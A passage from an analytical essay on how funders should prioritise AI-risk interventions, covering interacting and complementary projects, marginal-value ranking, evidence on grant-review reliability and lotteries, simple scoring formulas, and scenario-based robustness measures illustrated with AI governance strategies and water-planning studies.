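| $50 million | $50 million | 52.5% |

Spending the whole budget on the first danger is nearly as good as the best division in this example, and clearly better than an even split. But in experiments with 2,072 participants, Elga and colleagues found that people spread a hypothetical $100 million too evenly over three dangers and gave too little to those with low survival chances. Telling participants the factor by which the full budget would multiply each survival chance didn't help. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete budgets, each labelled with its effect on the overall risk, instead of one intervention at a time.

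The participants were members of the US public, so officials or grant-makers might do better. The effect also shrinks when the risks are small. In an online discussion of the study, Elga compared equal small improvements in the chances of surviving two dangers. If those chances are 80 and 99 per cent, improving the first yields about 24 per cent more benefit than improving the second. If they are 90 and 99 per cent, it yields 10 per cent more. A funder who estimates every risk at below one in ten can treat the reductions as roughly additive, and overlap is a much bigger concern.

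### Interventions that need each other

Some interventions do little until another is in place. Suppose a test finds 80 per cent of dangerous AI models before release, but developers hold back only 10 per cent of the models that fail. A rule would raise that to 90 per cent, but it has no effect without a test. A third option, a public reporting hotline, removes 10 per cent of the harm by itself.

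- The hotline scores 10, the test 0.8 × 0.1 = 8 per cent, and the rule 0.
- The top two remove at most 18 per cent of the harm.
- The test and the rule together remove 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent.

Rescoring after each choice solved the problem of overlap, but it doesn't work here, because after picking the hotline the funder would still score the test at 8 and the rule at 0. The funder can fix this by listing the test and the rule as a package, with their joint cost and benefit.

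Ratings can hide this dependence. In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, respondents judged importance assuming that somebody would apply the solutions. A high rating for tests of dangerous capabilities may therefore include the benefit of a rule that doesn't exist. If a funder also rates the rule, the funder counts the same benefit twice.

In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2025) compares the wider problem to an expedition into a dark cave, where touching patches of slime releases poison gas. Safety research is a heat lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is a flashlight, and restraint is the ability to stand still until the slime is gone. Better risk evaluation does little without restraint, just as a brighter flashlight does little for explorers who can't stop walking. In a later essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith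 argues that restraint matters because safety research takes time, but rejects giving up technical work to campaign almost exclusively for restraint.

A similar model has three pillars: technical alignment, careful decisions about deployment, and coordination among the organizations that could deploy powerful AI. Success requires a total of 100 points, so scores of 90, 5 and 5 are as good as 33, 33 and 34. The pillars are therefore largely substitutes, but each must meet a minimum, since even a perfect technical solution is useless if nobody adopts it. *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* treats its interventions as even closer substitutes. It describes four, including information security and standards with monitoring, and says that a big enough success at one could be sufficient even if the other three go poorly.

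Whether a funder should strengthen the weakest or the strongest part depends on which view is right. Suppose the three pillars have independent chances of success of 80, 80 and 20 per cent, and a grant can add 10 percentage points to one of them.

| Grant goes to | Chance if all three must succeed | Chance if one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| No pillar | 12.8% | 96.8% |
| The 20% pillar | 19.2% | 97.2% |
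| An 80% pillar | 14.4% | 98.4% |

The two extreme assumptions lead to opposite advice. Raters who score each pillar without agreeing on how the pillars combine may be answering different questions.

### How the budget changes the order

Most projects have diminishing returns, because the best researchers and easiest problems get the first money. Others achieve nothing below a minimum budget. In this invented comparison, the numbers are units of harm removed:

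| Spending | Research grants | Inspection agency |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 10 | 0 |
| $4 million | 15 | 0 |
| $6 million | 18 | 0 |
| $8 million | 19 | 30 |
| $10 million | 19.5 | 30 |

A funder with $6 million should spend it all on research, but one with $10 million should give $8 million to the agency and $2 million to research, which removes 40 units. A funder who allocates $2 million at a time to whichever option removes the most units will never fund the agency, because the first $2 million given to it removes none. The AI survey considered $10 million per area, and security research's low tractability scores may partly reflect a similar minimum below which funding has no effect.

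A funder comparing projects of this kind needs at least two or three estimates for each, at different budgets, because a single score can't show where returns begin or flatten.

### The case for ranking by marginal value

A small donor can often ignore most of these complications. If a donation changes little, the projects that other people fund are effectively fixed, and the donor can rank the options by what each would add:

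marginal value = harm without the donation − harm with it

In the opening example, if others already pay for user screening, the output filter has a marginal value of 0 and agent monitoring has a marginal value of 20. The donor needs only a correct list and doesn't have to search through combinations. Carlsmith likewise describes the goal as improving society's ability to handle the problem "on the margin", where the expected value is highest.

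There is good evidence for ranking projects one at a time when they don't interact. Cox (2012), in *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets*, simulated such cases and compared several ranking methods with the best possible choice of projects. Ranking by risk reduction per unit of cost achieved 98 to 100 per cent of the maximum possible reduction at all but the smallest budgets. Simple formulas that leave out costs, such as probability times impact, sometimes achieved as little as 60 per cent.

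The exception for small budgets arises because each project must be funded in full or not at all. A funder with $10 million might rank a $6 million project that removes 12 units of harm above two $5 million projects that remove 9 units each, because it removes more harm per dollar. But funding it leaves only $4 million, which is too little for either of the other projects, and those two together would remove 18 units.

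The donor also has to know what others will fund. Ten donors who read the same list may all fund its first entry, and the tenth donation may buy very little. In the table above, $2 million for an inspection agency is worth nothing if the agency has no other money, but 30 units if it has already raised $6 million. A published ranking should therefore state the date and funding it is based on. Large funders and governments can't treat the rest of the field as fixed, because their own grants change it, so they need to compare whole portfolios.

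Neither approach works well with vague options. Some critics object that labels such as "improving cooperation" and "AI alignment" are too coarse to compare at all. Improved cooperation could mean a crisis line between two governments or a shared testing standard for companies, and some versions would reduce the risks of both war and misaligned AI. Defenders reply that broad comparisons take much less work than detailed ones, which is a fair reason to use them to decide where to look first. But nobody can say how much the harms prevented by "cooperation" and "alignment" would overlap. For a crisis line and a testing standard, an evaluator can at least name the accidents each would stop, ask who already pays for something similar, and estimate how much harm is left to prevent.

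## Do expert scores predict results?

Nobody appears to have compared an AI scorecard with the later results of the interventions it ranked. The nearest evidence comes from research grants, where experts score thousands of proposals on set criteria and researchers can later count the papers, citations and patents that followed. Citations are a crude measure of scientific value and an even cruder measure of harm prevented, but researchers can at least check the scores against them.

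### Whether reviewers agree

If two reviewers disagree about a proposal's merits, at least one of their scores is a poor guide to its results. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison asked 43 experienced reviewers to score 25 applications that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded, some as first submitted and others after revision. The reviewers followed the NIH's procedures.

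The researchers found no agreement among the reviewers. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018), the university's account of the study, reports that each reviewer was consistent. But the reviewers had no common rule for turning weaknesses into a score, so two reviewers who each listed three weaknesses might give quite different scores.

Studies of this kind usually report reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications:

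reliability = variance between applications / (variance between applications + variance between reviewers)

The Wisconsin estimate of reliability was 0, with a 95 per cent interval from 0 to 0.14. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, argue that a study of only funded applications is likely to produce such a result. Suppose the variance is 1 between applications and 2 between reviewers, which gives a reliability of 0.33. If keeping only the best applications cuts the variance between them to 0.1, reliability drops to 0.05, even though the reviewers disagree no more than before. Erosheva and colleagues found reliabilities above 0.6 in two datasets that covered the full range of applications, one with 72 applications and the other with 2,076.

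Other studies that included weaker proposals are less encouraging. In one experiment, 412 scientists reviewed 48 NIH proposals, half of them unfunded, and agreed little on any of the agency's criteria. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. Averaging the three to five reviews that a typical application received raised it to between 0.50 and 0.65.

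The standard formula for the gain from averaging n reviews, each with reliability R, is

reliability of the average = nR / (1 + (n − 1)R)

By this formula, the Norwegian funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability. Three experts rated the first-place entry in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues. If AI experts agree about as well as Norwegian reviewers, three raters would give a reliability of only 0.40 to 0.55.

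Choosing specialists may not make reviewers agree more. Hesselberg and colleagues found that scores from reviewers picked for their knowledge of the subject differed by about 15 per cent more than scores from general panel members, the opposite of what they expected. However, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports high agreement among reviewers of European research fellowships, perhaps partly because most proposals were of high quality.

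### Whether better scores bring better results

Two economists examined 137,215 research grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. They compared each grant's percentile score, where 0 is the best, with its later output. Grants with scores one standard deviation worse, about 10 points, had on average 15 per cent fewer citations, 7 per cent fewer publications and 14 per cent fewer patents. These figures compare applicants with similar fields, publication records and institutions, so the applicants' reputations don't fully explain the link.

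Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds grants with worse scores. Within this group, the scores explained about 1 per cent of the variation in citations. A randomly chosen grant from the more cited half had a better score than one from the less cited half about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Of the grants with a perfect score of 0, 17 per cent produced no citations.

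Both findings can be true because a real difference in averages can be tiny next to the differences between individual grants. In the data of Fang and colleagues, each extra percentile point went with 9.6 fewer citations. The scores had a standard deviation of about 5.6 points and the citations one of about 600, so

correlation = 9.6 × 5.6 / 600 = 0.09

and the square of that, 0.008, is the share of the variation explained.

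The value of such a weak signal depends on how many grants a funder makes. Suppose one group of 1,000 grants has scores of 5 and another group of 1,000 has scores of 15. The first group should average 96 more citations per grant, with a standard error of about 27, so its advantage would be clear. With ten grants in each group, the standard error is about 270. A foundation that makes ten AI grants could therefore follow its scores and see no benefit, and it couldn't judge from the results whether the scores were any good.

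Fang and colleagues suspect that even the weak link is partly an artefact. Over the decades, papers attracted more citations and competition for funding grew, so newer grants tend to have both better scores and more citations. This can't explain the whole link, because the economists still found it when they compared only grants that the same committee had reviewed in the same year.

This research is often read as showing that reviewers can screen out bad proposals but can't rank good ones. They probably can screen out bad ones, but neither analysis can confirm it because both cover only funded grants. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* provides better evidence. It examined whether pairs of reviewers would put an application on the same side of a hypothetical funding line. They agreed on 81 to 82 per cent of the poorer applications and only 33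 to 35 per cent of the top-scoring ones. Part of that gap would be expected anyway, because the scores below the line covered a much wider range.

Outstanding scores from NIH panels do, however, help predict citations. Fang and colleagues found that grants with scores of 2 or better earned significantly more citations than the rest. The economists also found that scores predicted most near 0. Grants scored near 0 each produced about 0.05 more papers in the most cited 0.1 per cent than grants scored around 10. That difference is as large as the total number of such papers an average grant produced. It would be risky to assume that top scores in a small AI survey are as informative, because an NIH score averages the votes of a whole committee.

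### Drawing lots among near-equals

If reviewers can't rank good proposals, a funder can stop asking them to. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers identify the top 20 per cent and that the agency then choose among those at random or according to its priorities. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) describes the usual design of a partial lottery, in which the funder accepts the best proposals, rejects the worst and draws lots among the rest.

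*基金申请书难分高下，多国采用“抽签”打破评审僵局* (冯, 2026), a Chinese summary of a *Nature* feature, reports that more than ten funders have tried some form of lottery, with 11 new cases since 2022. The Swiss National Science Foundation uses the most cautious form. Its statisticians give each proposal a range of possible ranks, and it draws lots only among sound proposals near the funding line that the reviewers' scores can't separate. The British Academy goes further with its small research grants and enters every proposal that passes a quality check, which is about 60 per cent of applications. Applications have risen from around 600 a round to more than 1,100, so some of the time saved on ranking probably goes into checking more proposals.

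A lottery with sharp cutoffs can bring back the arbitrariness it was meant to remove. In an example from *Smooth Partial Lotteries*, two proposals each have a one-half chance of winning the last award. If a third proposal's score rises slightly and it enters the draw, its chance jumps from zero to one-third, and the other two proposals' chances fall to one-third. The paper proposes lotteries in which the odds change gradually with the score. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) instead uses an interval for each proposal's quality, which can account for both reviewers' errors and luck in the research itself.

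The main drawback of a lottery is that it ignores the information in the scores. In the NIH data, each 10-point improvement in percentile score went with about 96 more citations per grant, which is a lot to give up if the agency has already paid for the scores. A lottery makes more sense when a committee would otherwise spend days arguing over differences it can't detect.

The Health Research Council of New Zealand began drawing lots among short-listed applicants in 2013. In *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues compared winners with losers, following 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. The lottery gave stronger and weaker applicants the same odds, so the comparison measures the effect of funding rather than the accuracy of the scores. An AI funder could test its scores by setting aside a small part of its budget for projects drawn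 at random from the whole range of scores, then checking whether the high-scoring ones did better.

### When a simple sum beats an expert

Poor prediction is a reason to drop a scorecard only if the alternative predicts better, and the usual alternative is a committee's overall impression. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared such impressions with simple formulas that add up pieces of information, or cues. Two of the cases concern graduate students in psychology:

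- At the University of Illinois, 80 judges predicted the first-year grades of 90 students from ten cues, including test scores, college grades and ratings by peers.
- At the University of Oregon, an admissions committee rated applicants, and the faculty rated the same people a few years later. The formulas used three cues: test scores, college grades and how selective the applicant's college was.

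The table gives the correlation of each method with the actual outcome, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Method | Illinois grades | Oregon faculty ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Random weights | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Equal weights | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Statistically fitted weights, tested on new cases | 0.57 | 0.38 |

To test random weights, Dawes and a colleague put the cues on a common scale, made sure that a higher value always pointed to a better outcome, and drew 10,000 sets of weights. The average set still predicted outcomes better than the judges did. Equal weights did even better. They also outperformed the fitted weights, because small samples give unstable estimates of the best weights.

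The Oregon comparison is weaker than it looks. The committee's figure is based on only 23 of the 111 students, so its 95 per cent interval is roughly −0.24 to 0.56. The Illinois result is much stronger, as none of the 80 judges did better than equal weights.

Weights matter so little here because different sums of the same cues tend to agree. For two standardized cues X and Y with correlation r,

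correlation between X + 2Y and 2X + Y = (4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r)

One sum gives Y twice the weight of X, and the other gives X twice the weight of Y. The two sums correlate at 0.80 if the cues are unrelated, 0.93 if the cues correlate at 0.5, and 0.50 if they correlate at −0.5. Dawes therefore limits the claim to cues that aren't negatively correlated. AI funders can't assume their cues meet this condition, because important projects may also be the hard ones, as with confidential computing in the security workshop.

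Dawes argues that the judges did poorly because people are good at noticing which information matters but bad at combining it. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a formula based on the features the doctors had recorded did.

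### How much of this carries over to AI

Dawes explains that the formulas work only if the cues are related to the outcome and someone knows whether each cue predicts a higher or lower result. Researchers also could not have shown that the formulas worked without grades and ratings to check them against.

AI funders have some plausible cues, such as a team's record, the results of a pilot or a developer's written promise to use a tool, but nobody has measured how well any of these predicts success in reducing AI risk. It can also be unclear whether a cue should raise or lower a project's score. For example, a partnership with a large AI developer may give researchers access to better models but make them less independent, so a scorecard that counts it as a strength could be adding points for a weakness.

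Outcomes are the hardest condition to meet, but a funder can record some within a couple of years, without waiting for a catastrophe, such as whether a developer adopted a test or how often attackers got past a filter. Dawes also argues that a sum of sensible cues is worth using where nobody can measure the outcome. His example is the Denver police, who wanted a new type of bullet in 1974. Two researchers asked policymakers what mattered to them and reduced the answers to stopping power, injury and danger to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the three equally, and the city adopted a bullet that had more stopping power than the old one and was less likely to injure.

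This is a good way to separate questions of value from questions of fact, and an AI institute could copy it. But the ballistics experts were rating physical properties they understood well, whereas raters who give a research area 5 for importance are predicting the outcome itself. Dawes's formulas replaced that kind of overall judgement, so his results support a scorecard built from things raters can observe much more than one that multiplies two broad opinions.

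### Better decisions or only more confidence

A committee may feel surer of its choice after filling in a scorecard even if the choice is no better. Douglas Hubbard, a consultant who writes about measurement, compares popular scoring methods to a placebo for this reason. In one experiment he cites, people trained to detect lies judged videotaped interrogations less accurately than untrained people, but with more confidence. In another, extra information about college football games made people more confident in their predictions but no more accurate.

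These experiments didn't test scorecards. They are a good reason to ignore a committee's statement that scoring helped, but they don't show that it failed to help. Hubbard would replace the scores with estimated probabilities and amounts, which others can check later. That is a fair standard for funders who can produce such estimates. For other funders, the relevant comparison is still between scorecards and open discussion, which has its own faults. Hamilton recounts earlier work by the Wisconsin group, which found that different panels ended up further apart when reviewers met to discuss their scores.

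Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony proposed a middle course in 2019, which they call the mediating assessments protocol. It uses scores to prepare a decision and leaves the final choice to judgement:

1. Before looking at the options in detail, the committee lists the few assessments that the decision depends on.
2. Different people make each assessment separately, from facts and, where possible, by comparison with similar past cases.
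3. Nobody gives an overall opinion until all the assessments are finished. The committee then looks at them together, discusses them and decides.

For a grant to build a test for dangerous AI models, one person might assess whether the team can build it and another whether developers would use it. Neither would know the other's rating, so the first person's enthusiasm for the team couldn't raise the second's estimate of how many developers would use the test.

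Support for this protocol comes mainly from hiring, where structured interviews predict job performance better than free conversation does. In the 1950s, Kahneman had interviewers for the Israeli army rate recruits on six traits, one at a time, before giving an overall impression. The sum of the six ratings predicted the recruits' later performance better than the old interviews had. The overall impression did about as well as the sum, which suggests that intuition can be useful if it comes after the separate ratings.

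AI funders have no equivalent of the early feedback armies get on how their recruits perform. Structure alone also has limits, since the NIH grant reviewers who disagreed so widely were already using a detailed form. Hesselberg and colleagues found about 6 per cent less disagreement when reviewers had to assess an application in depth, and they expect clearer criteria and more structured formats to bring only small improvements. These gains are modest, but asking people to write down separate ratings before they meet takes very little effort.

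## What does a table of options against scenarios show?

Even a good prediction about an AI intervention usually holds for only one kind of future. A licensing law that works while three companies lead the field may fail if anyone can run a dangerous model at home. Scenario planners therefore imagine several futures and judge how each option would do in each one. They look for robust options, which perform acceptably across many futures.

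Convergence Analysis, an organization that studies AI strategy, bases its case for this method on the poor record of forecasting. AI experts disagree widely, and their answers shift with the wording of the question. In a 2019 tournament on AI progress, forecasters on the site Metaculus only narrowly beat chance. In another tournament, subject experts and people with strong forecasting records debated for months, but their estimates of AI risk did not converge. Forecasters also can't work out a base rate, because there have been no earlier transitions to advanced AI.

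Convergence Analysis advises planners to prepare for several plausible futures instead of relying on one prediction, but it still wants them to make forecasts. If a plan works in some futures and fails in others, planners have to decide which futures are more likely, and they now know which question to forecast. The case for this approach is reasonable but modest, because planners still need probabilities whenever no option does well in every future.

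### Twenty policy options for Europe

CFG used five scenarios in its work on AI preparedness. In Plateau, progress slows. In Big AI, a few companies dominate. In Arms Race, the United States and China compete for the lead. In Diplomacy, an accident or strong evidence of danger brings governments together. In Takeoff, AI systems automate their own improvement.

Seven CFG staff members independently judged more than forty options, rating each one's urgency, political tractability and difficulty from 1 to 3. They also noted which scenarios made an option especially valuable and which might make it harmful, but CFG describes no rating scale for this. Finally, they stated their overall confidence in each option and voted for their top ten. CFG kept twenty options that it judged strong across the scenarios, giving extra weight to those with high confidence and many votes.

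Each option comes with a short note on its robustness. The table shows how CFG described three of them.

| Option | Plateau | Big AI | Arms Race | Diplomacy | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single EU capital market | Valuable | Critical | Critical | Important | Essential |
| Joint AI research centre | Valuable | Important | Critical | Critical | Highly valuable |
| Partnership with countries such as Japan and Canada | Valuable | Critical | Essential | Important | Moderate value |

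The lack of bad marks in these rows isn't reassuring, because the words mostly describe needs rather than results. CFG considers a single capital market essential in Takeoff because Europe would have to raise money quickly, but it also gives the option the lowest rating for political tractability and the highest for difficulty. If governments have a 10 per cent chance of completing the market in time, the expected benefit is only a tenth of what the completed market would bring.

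CFG says that all twenty options perform well in all five scenarios, but its selection rule required only that an option be valuable in more than one, so an option could pass and still do harm in another. CFG flagged an option as potentially controversial if at least three of the seven evaluators saw significant downsides in specific scenarios, but flagged options could still be selected. Three is a high threshold for a warning. If each evaluator has an independent one-in-four chance of noticing a real danger, at least one will notice it 87 per cent of the time, but three or more will do so only 24 per cent of the time.

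The selection rule also works against interventions that serve as insurance against a single scenario. For example, a plan for shutting down runaway AI systems might be useless in four scenarios but save millions of lives in Takeoff. CFG acknowledges that its list may leave out important interventions that suit only one scenario.

Even the simple ratings need checking. CFG's summary and conclusion each list six very urgent options, but only four are on both lists. The other two are hiring AI experts and protecting models from misuse in the summary, and digital regulation and semiconductors in the conclusion.

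### Testing options on the scenarios that suggested them

CFG used its scenarios both to identify options and to test them. Someone who devises a policy with five futures in mind will probably produce one that does well in them, especially if the judges are colleagues who know the same scenarios. The test results are therefore weak evidence of how the policy would do in a sixth future.

The table is still some evidence, because part of the longlist came from academic literature and other institutes, and more than half of the longlist was probably rejected. A stronger test would be to settle the list first, then ask outsiders to write new scenarios and to look for futures in which the options do harm. They might describe a financial crash that halts AI investment just after Europe has built large data centres, or an arms race that turns into a takeoff.

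Such combinations matter because the effect of one feature of the future can depend on another, and rating each feature separately would miss this. In an example from Convergence Analysis, people might prefer advanced AI to arrive in 20 years rather than five, but might prefer it sooner if alignment turns out to be easy.

The number of possible scenarios soon becomes unmanageable as features are added. Convergence Analysis puts the limit for judging by hand at about four to six features. It describes one study that listed 14 features with 47 possible values between them, which combine into 15,116,544 futures. Rather than rate options in all of them, the researchers surveyed experts on each feature and used a computer to find four scenarios that captured clusters of their answers. Four scenarios are manageable, but they depend on the expert forecasts that scenario planning was supposed to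 supplement.

### Three strategies on one map

In *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, Sammy Martin, Justin Bullock and Corin Katzke name the best option for each future instead of describing how every option fares. They compare three strategies:

- Cooperative development: several companies and countries continue to build AI under regulation, with an emphasis on defensive uses such as cybersecurity.
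- Strategic advantage: one country or a small alliance tries to build advanced AI before its rivals.
- Global moratorium: governments agree to stop development beyond a certain level until they have reliable safeguards.

Their futures differ in how soon transformative AI arrives, from about three years to more than 30, and in how hard it is to align, on a scale from 1 to 10. At levels 1 to 3, current training methods are enough. Levels 4 to 7 require methods that are still experimental, and levels 8 to 10 require fundamentally new ones or mean that alignment is impossible. In rough outline, the corners of their map look like this:

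| | Under 5 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Easy alignment | Strategic advantage | Cooperative development |
| Very hard alignment | Global moratorium | Cooperative development |

Martin, Bullock and Katzke add that a moratorium becomes more attractive when time is extremely short, even if alignment is easy. Their map assumes that all three strategies are feasible in principle and that the reader has no prior preference among them. They consider a moratorium the hardest of the three to bring about, but the map leaves this out. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's table also has no column for ease of implementation.

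A reader also has to know which cell applies, and this can change over time without any new evidence. When the essay appeared in December 2024, someone who expected transformative AI in six years had medium timelines. By December 2026, the same expected date was four years away, which put them in the short-timelines category.

One commenter objected that cooperative development is the better choice only if alignment is almost certainly easy. Even a modest chance of hard alignment favours a moratorium, the commenter argued, because misaligned AI would do far more damage than a delay. An invented table of losses makes the argument precise:

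| | Easy alignment | Hard alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative development | 0 | 100 |
| Global moratorium | 5 | 5 |

If p is the probability that alignment is hard, cooperative development has an expected loss of 100p and the moratorium has a loss of 5, so the moratorium is better whenever p is above 5 per cent. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that alignment is easy might look up "easy" on the map and choose cooperation, even though its expected loss is 10, twice that of the moratorium.

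One of the essay's authors replied that the map gives the best strategy for someone who is certain about the future, and agreed that a calculation with probabilities would probably favour a moratorium more. But a half-successful moratorium could be the worst outcome, because cautious developers would lose their lead while others continued. Suppose the moratorium fails half the time, and failure brings a loss of 100 if alignment is hard and 20 if it is easy. The moratorium's expected losses then rise to 52.5 and 12.5, and it beats cooperative development only if p is above 21 per cent.

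This reply weakens the case for a moratorium, but the commenter's point about unequal losses still holds. The commenter also made an exception for a moratorium that might permanently prevent safe AI, which would make delay much more harmful. A reader needs estimates of these losses and probabilities to settle the matter, and a map that names only the best option in each cell contains none of them.

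### Four meanings of "robust"

After putting a number in every cell, the planner still has to combine the numbers. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) quotes a common definition of a robust option as one that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures. Planners can calculate this in several ways.

In this invented example, the numbers are units of harm prevented:

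| Option | Slow progress | Steady progress | Sudden leap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 10 |
| B | 55 | 50 | 45 |
| C | 70 | 70 | 15 |

Four common measures are:

- Average: the sum of an option's scores divided by the number of scenarios.
- Worst case: the option's lowest score.
- Maximum regret: the largest gap, in any scenario, between the option's score and the best score available there. A small number is good.
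- Threshold count: the number of scenarios in which the option scores above a chosen level, here 65.

For example, Option C is 20 points below the best score if progress is slow, equal to it if progress is steady, and 30 points below it if there is a sudden leap, so its maximum regret is 30.

| Measure | A | B | C | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 53.3 | 50.0 | 51.7 | A |
| Worst case | 10 | 45 | 15 | B |
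| Maximum regret | 35 | 35 | 30 | C |
| Scenarios above 65 | 1 | 0 | 2 | C |

A planner could call any of the three options robust. Changing only the threshold can also put any of them first. Option B does best with a threshold of 40, C with 65 and A with 80.

The worst-case rule and the regret rule usually lead to different choices, though people sometimes confuse them, as *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points out. The worst-case rule protects against a bad result, while the regret rule also protects against missing a large benefit. Decision theorists agree on rejecting an option that another dominates, but they have no agreed rule for choosing among the rest. According to *The Best of Many Robustness Criteria in Decision Making* (2024), the worst-case and regret rules follow from assumptions that seem natural but contradict one another.

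The choice of metric must depend on the decision. *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) suggests a threshold where a system must meet a fixed requirement, such as supplying a city with enough water, and regret where planners also fear spending too much on equipment they won't need. It suggests giving more weight to the worst futures when failure would be more severe. An AI institute with a legal limit on acceptable risk could use a threshold, while a foundation worried about wasting its budget might prefer regret.

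Maximum regret is also prone to rank reversal. Suppose somebody adds Option D, which prevents 60 units of harm in a sudden leap and none otherwise. The best score for a sudden leap rises from 45 to 60, so the maximum regrets become 50 for A, 35 for B, 45 for C and 90 for D. Option B now beats C, even though D is the worst of the four by this measure. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) warns that firms could exploit this when proposing projects for funding. It suggests comparing each option with the median option instead of the best, which may make this harder.

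### Counting a scenario twice

An average can change just because the planner describes one future in more detail. Suppose the planner divides the sudden leap into one led by a company and one led by a government, and every option scores the same in both. The table now has four scenarios, and B has the best average. Dividing a different scenario produces a different winner:

| Scenario counted twice | A | B | C | Best average |
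|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 50.0 | 51.7 | A |
| Slow progress | 62.5 | 51.3 | 56.3 | A |
| Steady progress | 55.0 | 50.0 | 56.3 | C |
| Sudden leap | 42.5 | 48.8 | 42.5 | B |

The simple average treats every listed scenario as equally likely. Splitting the sudden leap into two scenarios raises its share from a third to a half, just as splitting a criterion can raise its weight. If the other two scenarios are equally likely, B has the best average when the chance of a sudden leap is above 39 per cent. A planner who thinks the chance is about that high should openly argue for a specific probability instead of letting the number of scenarios determine it.

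Counting the scenarios in which an option passes a threshold relies on the same hidden probabilities as averaging its scores. If every score above the threshold becomes 1 and every other score becomes 0, the option's average score is the share of scenarios in which it passes. Mogensen and Thorstad argue that such a count needs a measure that behaves like a uniform probability distribution over the futures. They find it hard to answer the objection that this introduces probabilities without acknowledging them. The objection is serious because many planners turn to robustness when they believe they can't assign probabilities.

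The same caution applies to the map of governance strategies. Levels 8 to 10 take up three tenths of the difficulty scale, but the chance that alignment is very hard isn't necessarily 30 per cent. So a strategy may cover much of the map even if the futures it covers are unlikely.

Worst cases and maximum regrets stay the same when a planner lists a scenario twice, but a few extreme scenarios usually decide the result. If the planner adds a fourth scenario in which B scores 5 and the other options score 40, B drops from first to last when the options are ranked by worst case, however unlikely that scenario is.

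### How much the measures disagree in practice

Water planners have compared these measures on more realistic problems. *How should robustness be defined for water systems planning under change?* (Herman, Reed and colleagues, 2015) compared two regret-based and two threshold-based measures using drought plans for utilities in North Carolina, and found that the choice of measure could lead to substantially different plans.

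The utilities wanted reservoirs more than 20 per cent full in over 99 per cent of years, restrictions on customers in fewer than 20 per cent of years, and worst-case costs below a 5 per cent limit. Reed and Herman (2016), in *Problem framing challenges for water systems planning under change*, report that only one of the measures led to a plan that met all three requirements. That measure matched the requirements most closely because it used thresholds for several objectives at once.

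They also found that growth in demand affected success more than hydrology did. Planners who varied only the climate in their scenarios could have missed the main danger.

McPhail and colleagues measured the disagreement in three cases: 72 plans for Adelaide's water supply in 125 futures, 19 ways of operating Lake Como in Italy in 28 futures, and 11 flood plans for a simplified Dutch river in 3,000 futures. For every pair of plans, they checked whether two measures ranked the plans in the same order. The table gives the share of pairs that both measures ranked the same way.

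| Measures | Adelaide supply | Como floods | Como irrigation | Dutch flood damage | Dutch casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average and worst case | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Average and maximum regret | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 89% |
| Worst case and maximum regret | 46% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 89% |

Outside Adelaide, these three measures agreed on at least 89 per cent of pairs. Agreement was lower for Adelaide, but much of the disagreement there came from ties rather than opposite rankings. In the worst future, many of the plans failed to meet demand in any year, so the worst-case measure ranked them as equal while the other measures could still give them different ranks.

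Some other definitions of "robust" conflict much more. One measure adds up how far a plan's results fall below its own median, so a plan can score well by being steadily mediocre. For irrigation from Lake Como, this measure and maximum regret ranked only 6 per cent of pairs of plans in the same order, so the two rankings were almost opposite. For floods on the same lake, the figure was 97 per cent.

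Two of the same researchers had earlier compared five measures on Lake Como, from the most optimistic to the most pessimistic. They found that a measure that doesn't fit the decision-maker's attitude to risk can make the system's future performance look worse than it would be. For example, an analyst who assumes a cautious operator will simulate the wrong decisions if the real operator takes more risks.

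Measures can also agree about the near future and disagree later. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compared climate policies by maximum regret and by mean regret. The results were similar until 2050, then differed on when the world should start removing more carbon dioxide than it emits. If all futures count equally, ranking by mean regret is the same as ranking by average performance, since

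mean regret = average of the best scores − the option's average score

and the average of the best scores is the same for every option.

McPhail and colleagues explain that all rankings are stable when one option beats another in every future. The choice of measure affects the ranking when options do well in different futures. Each of the three AI governance strategies is the best choice somewhere on the map, so the high agreement in the Dutch case gives little reason to expect similar agreement on how to rank them.

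### Finding failures and repairing plans

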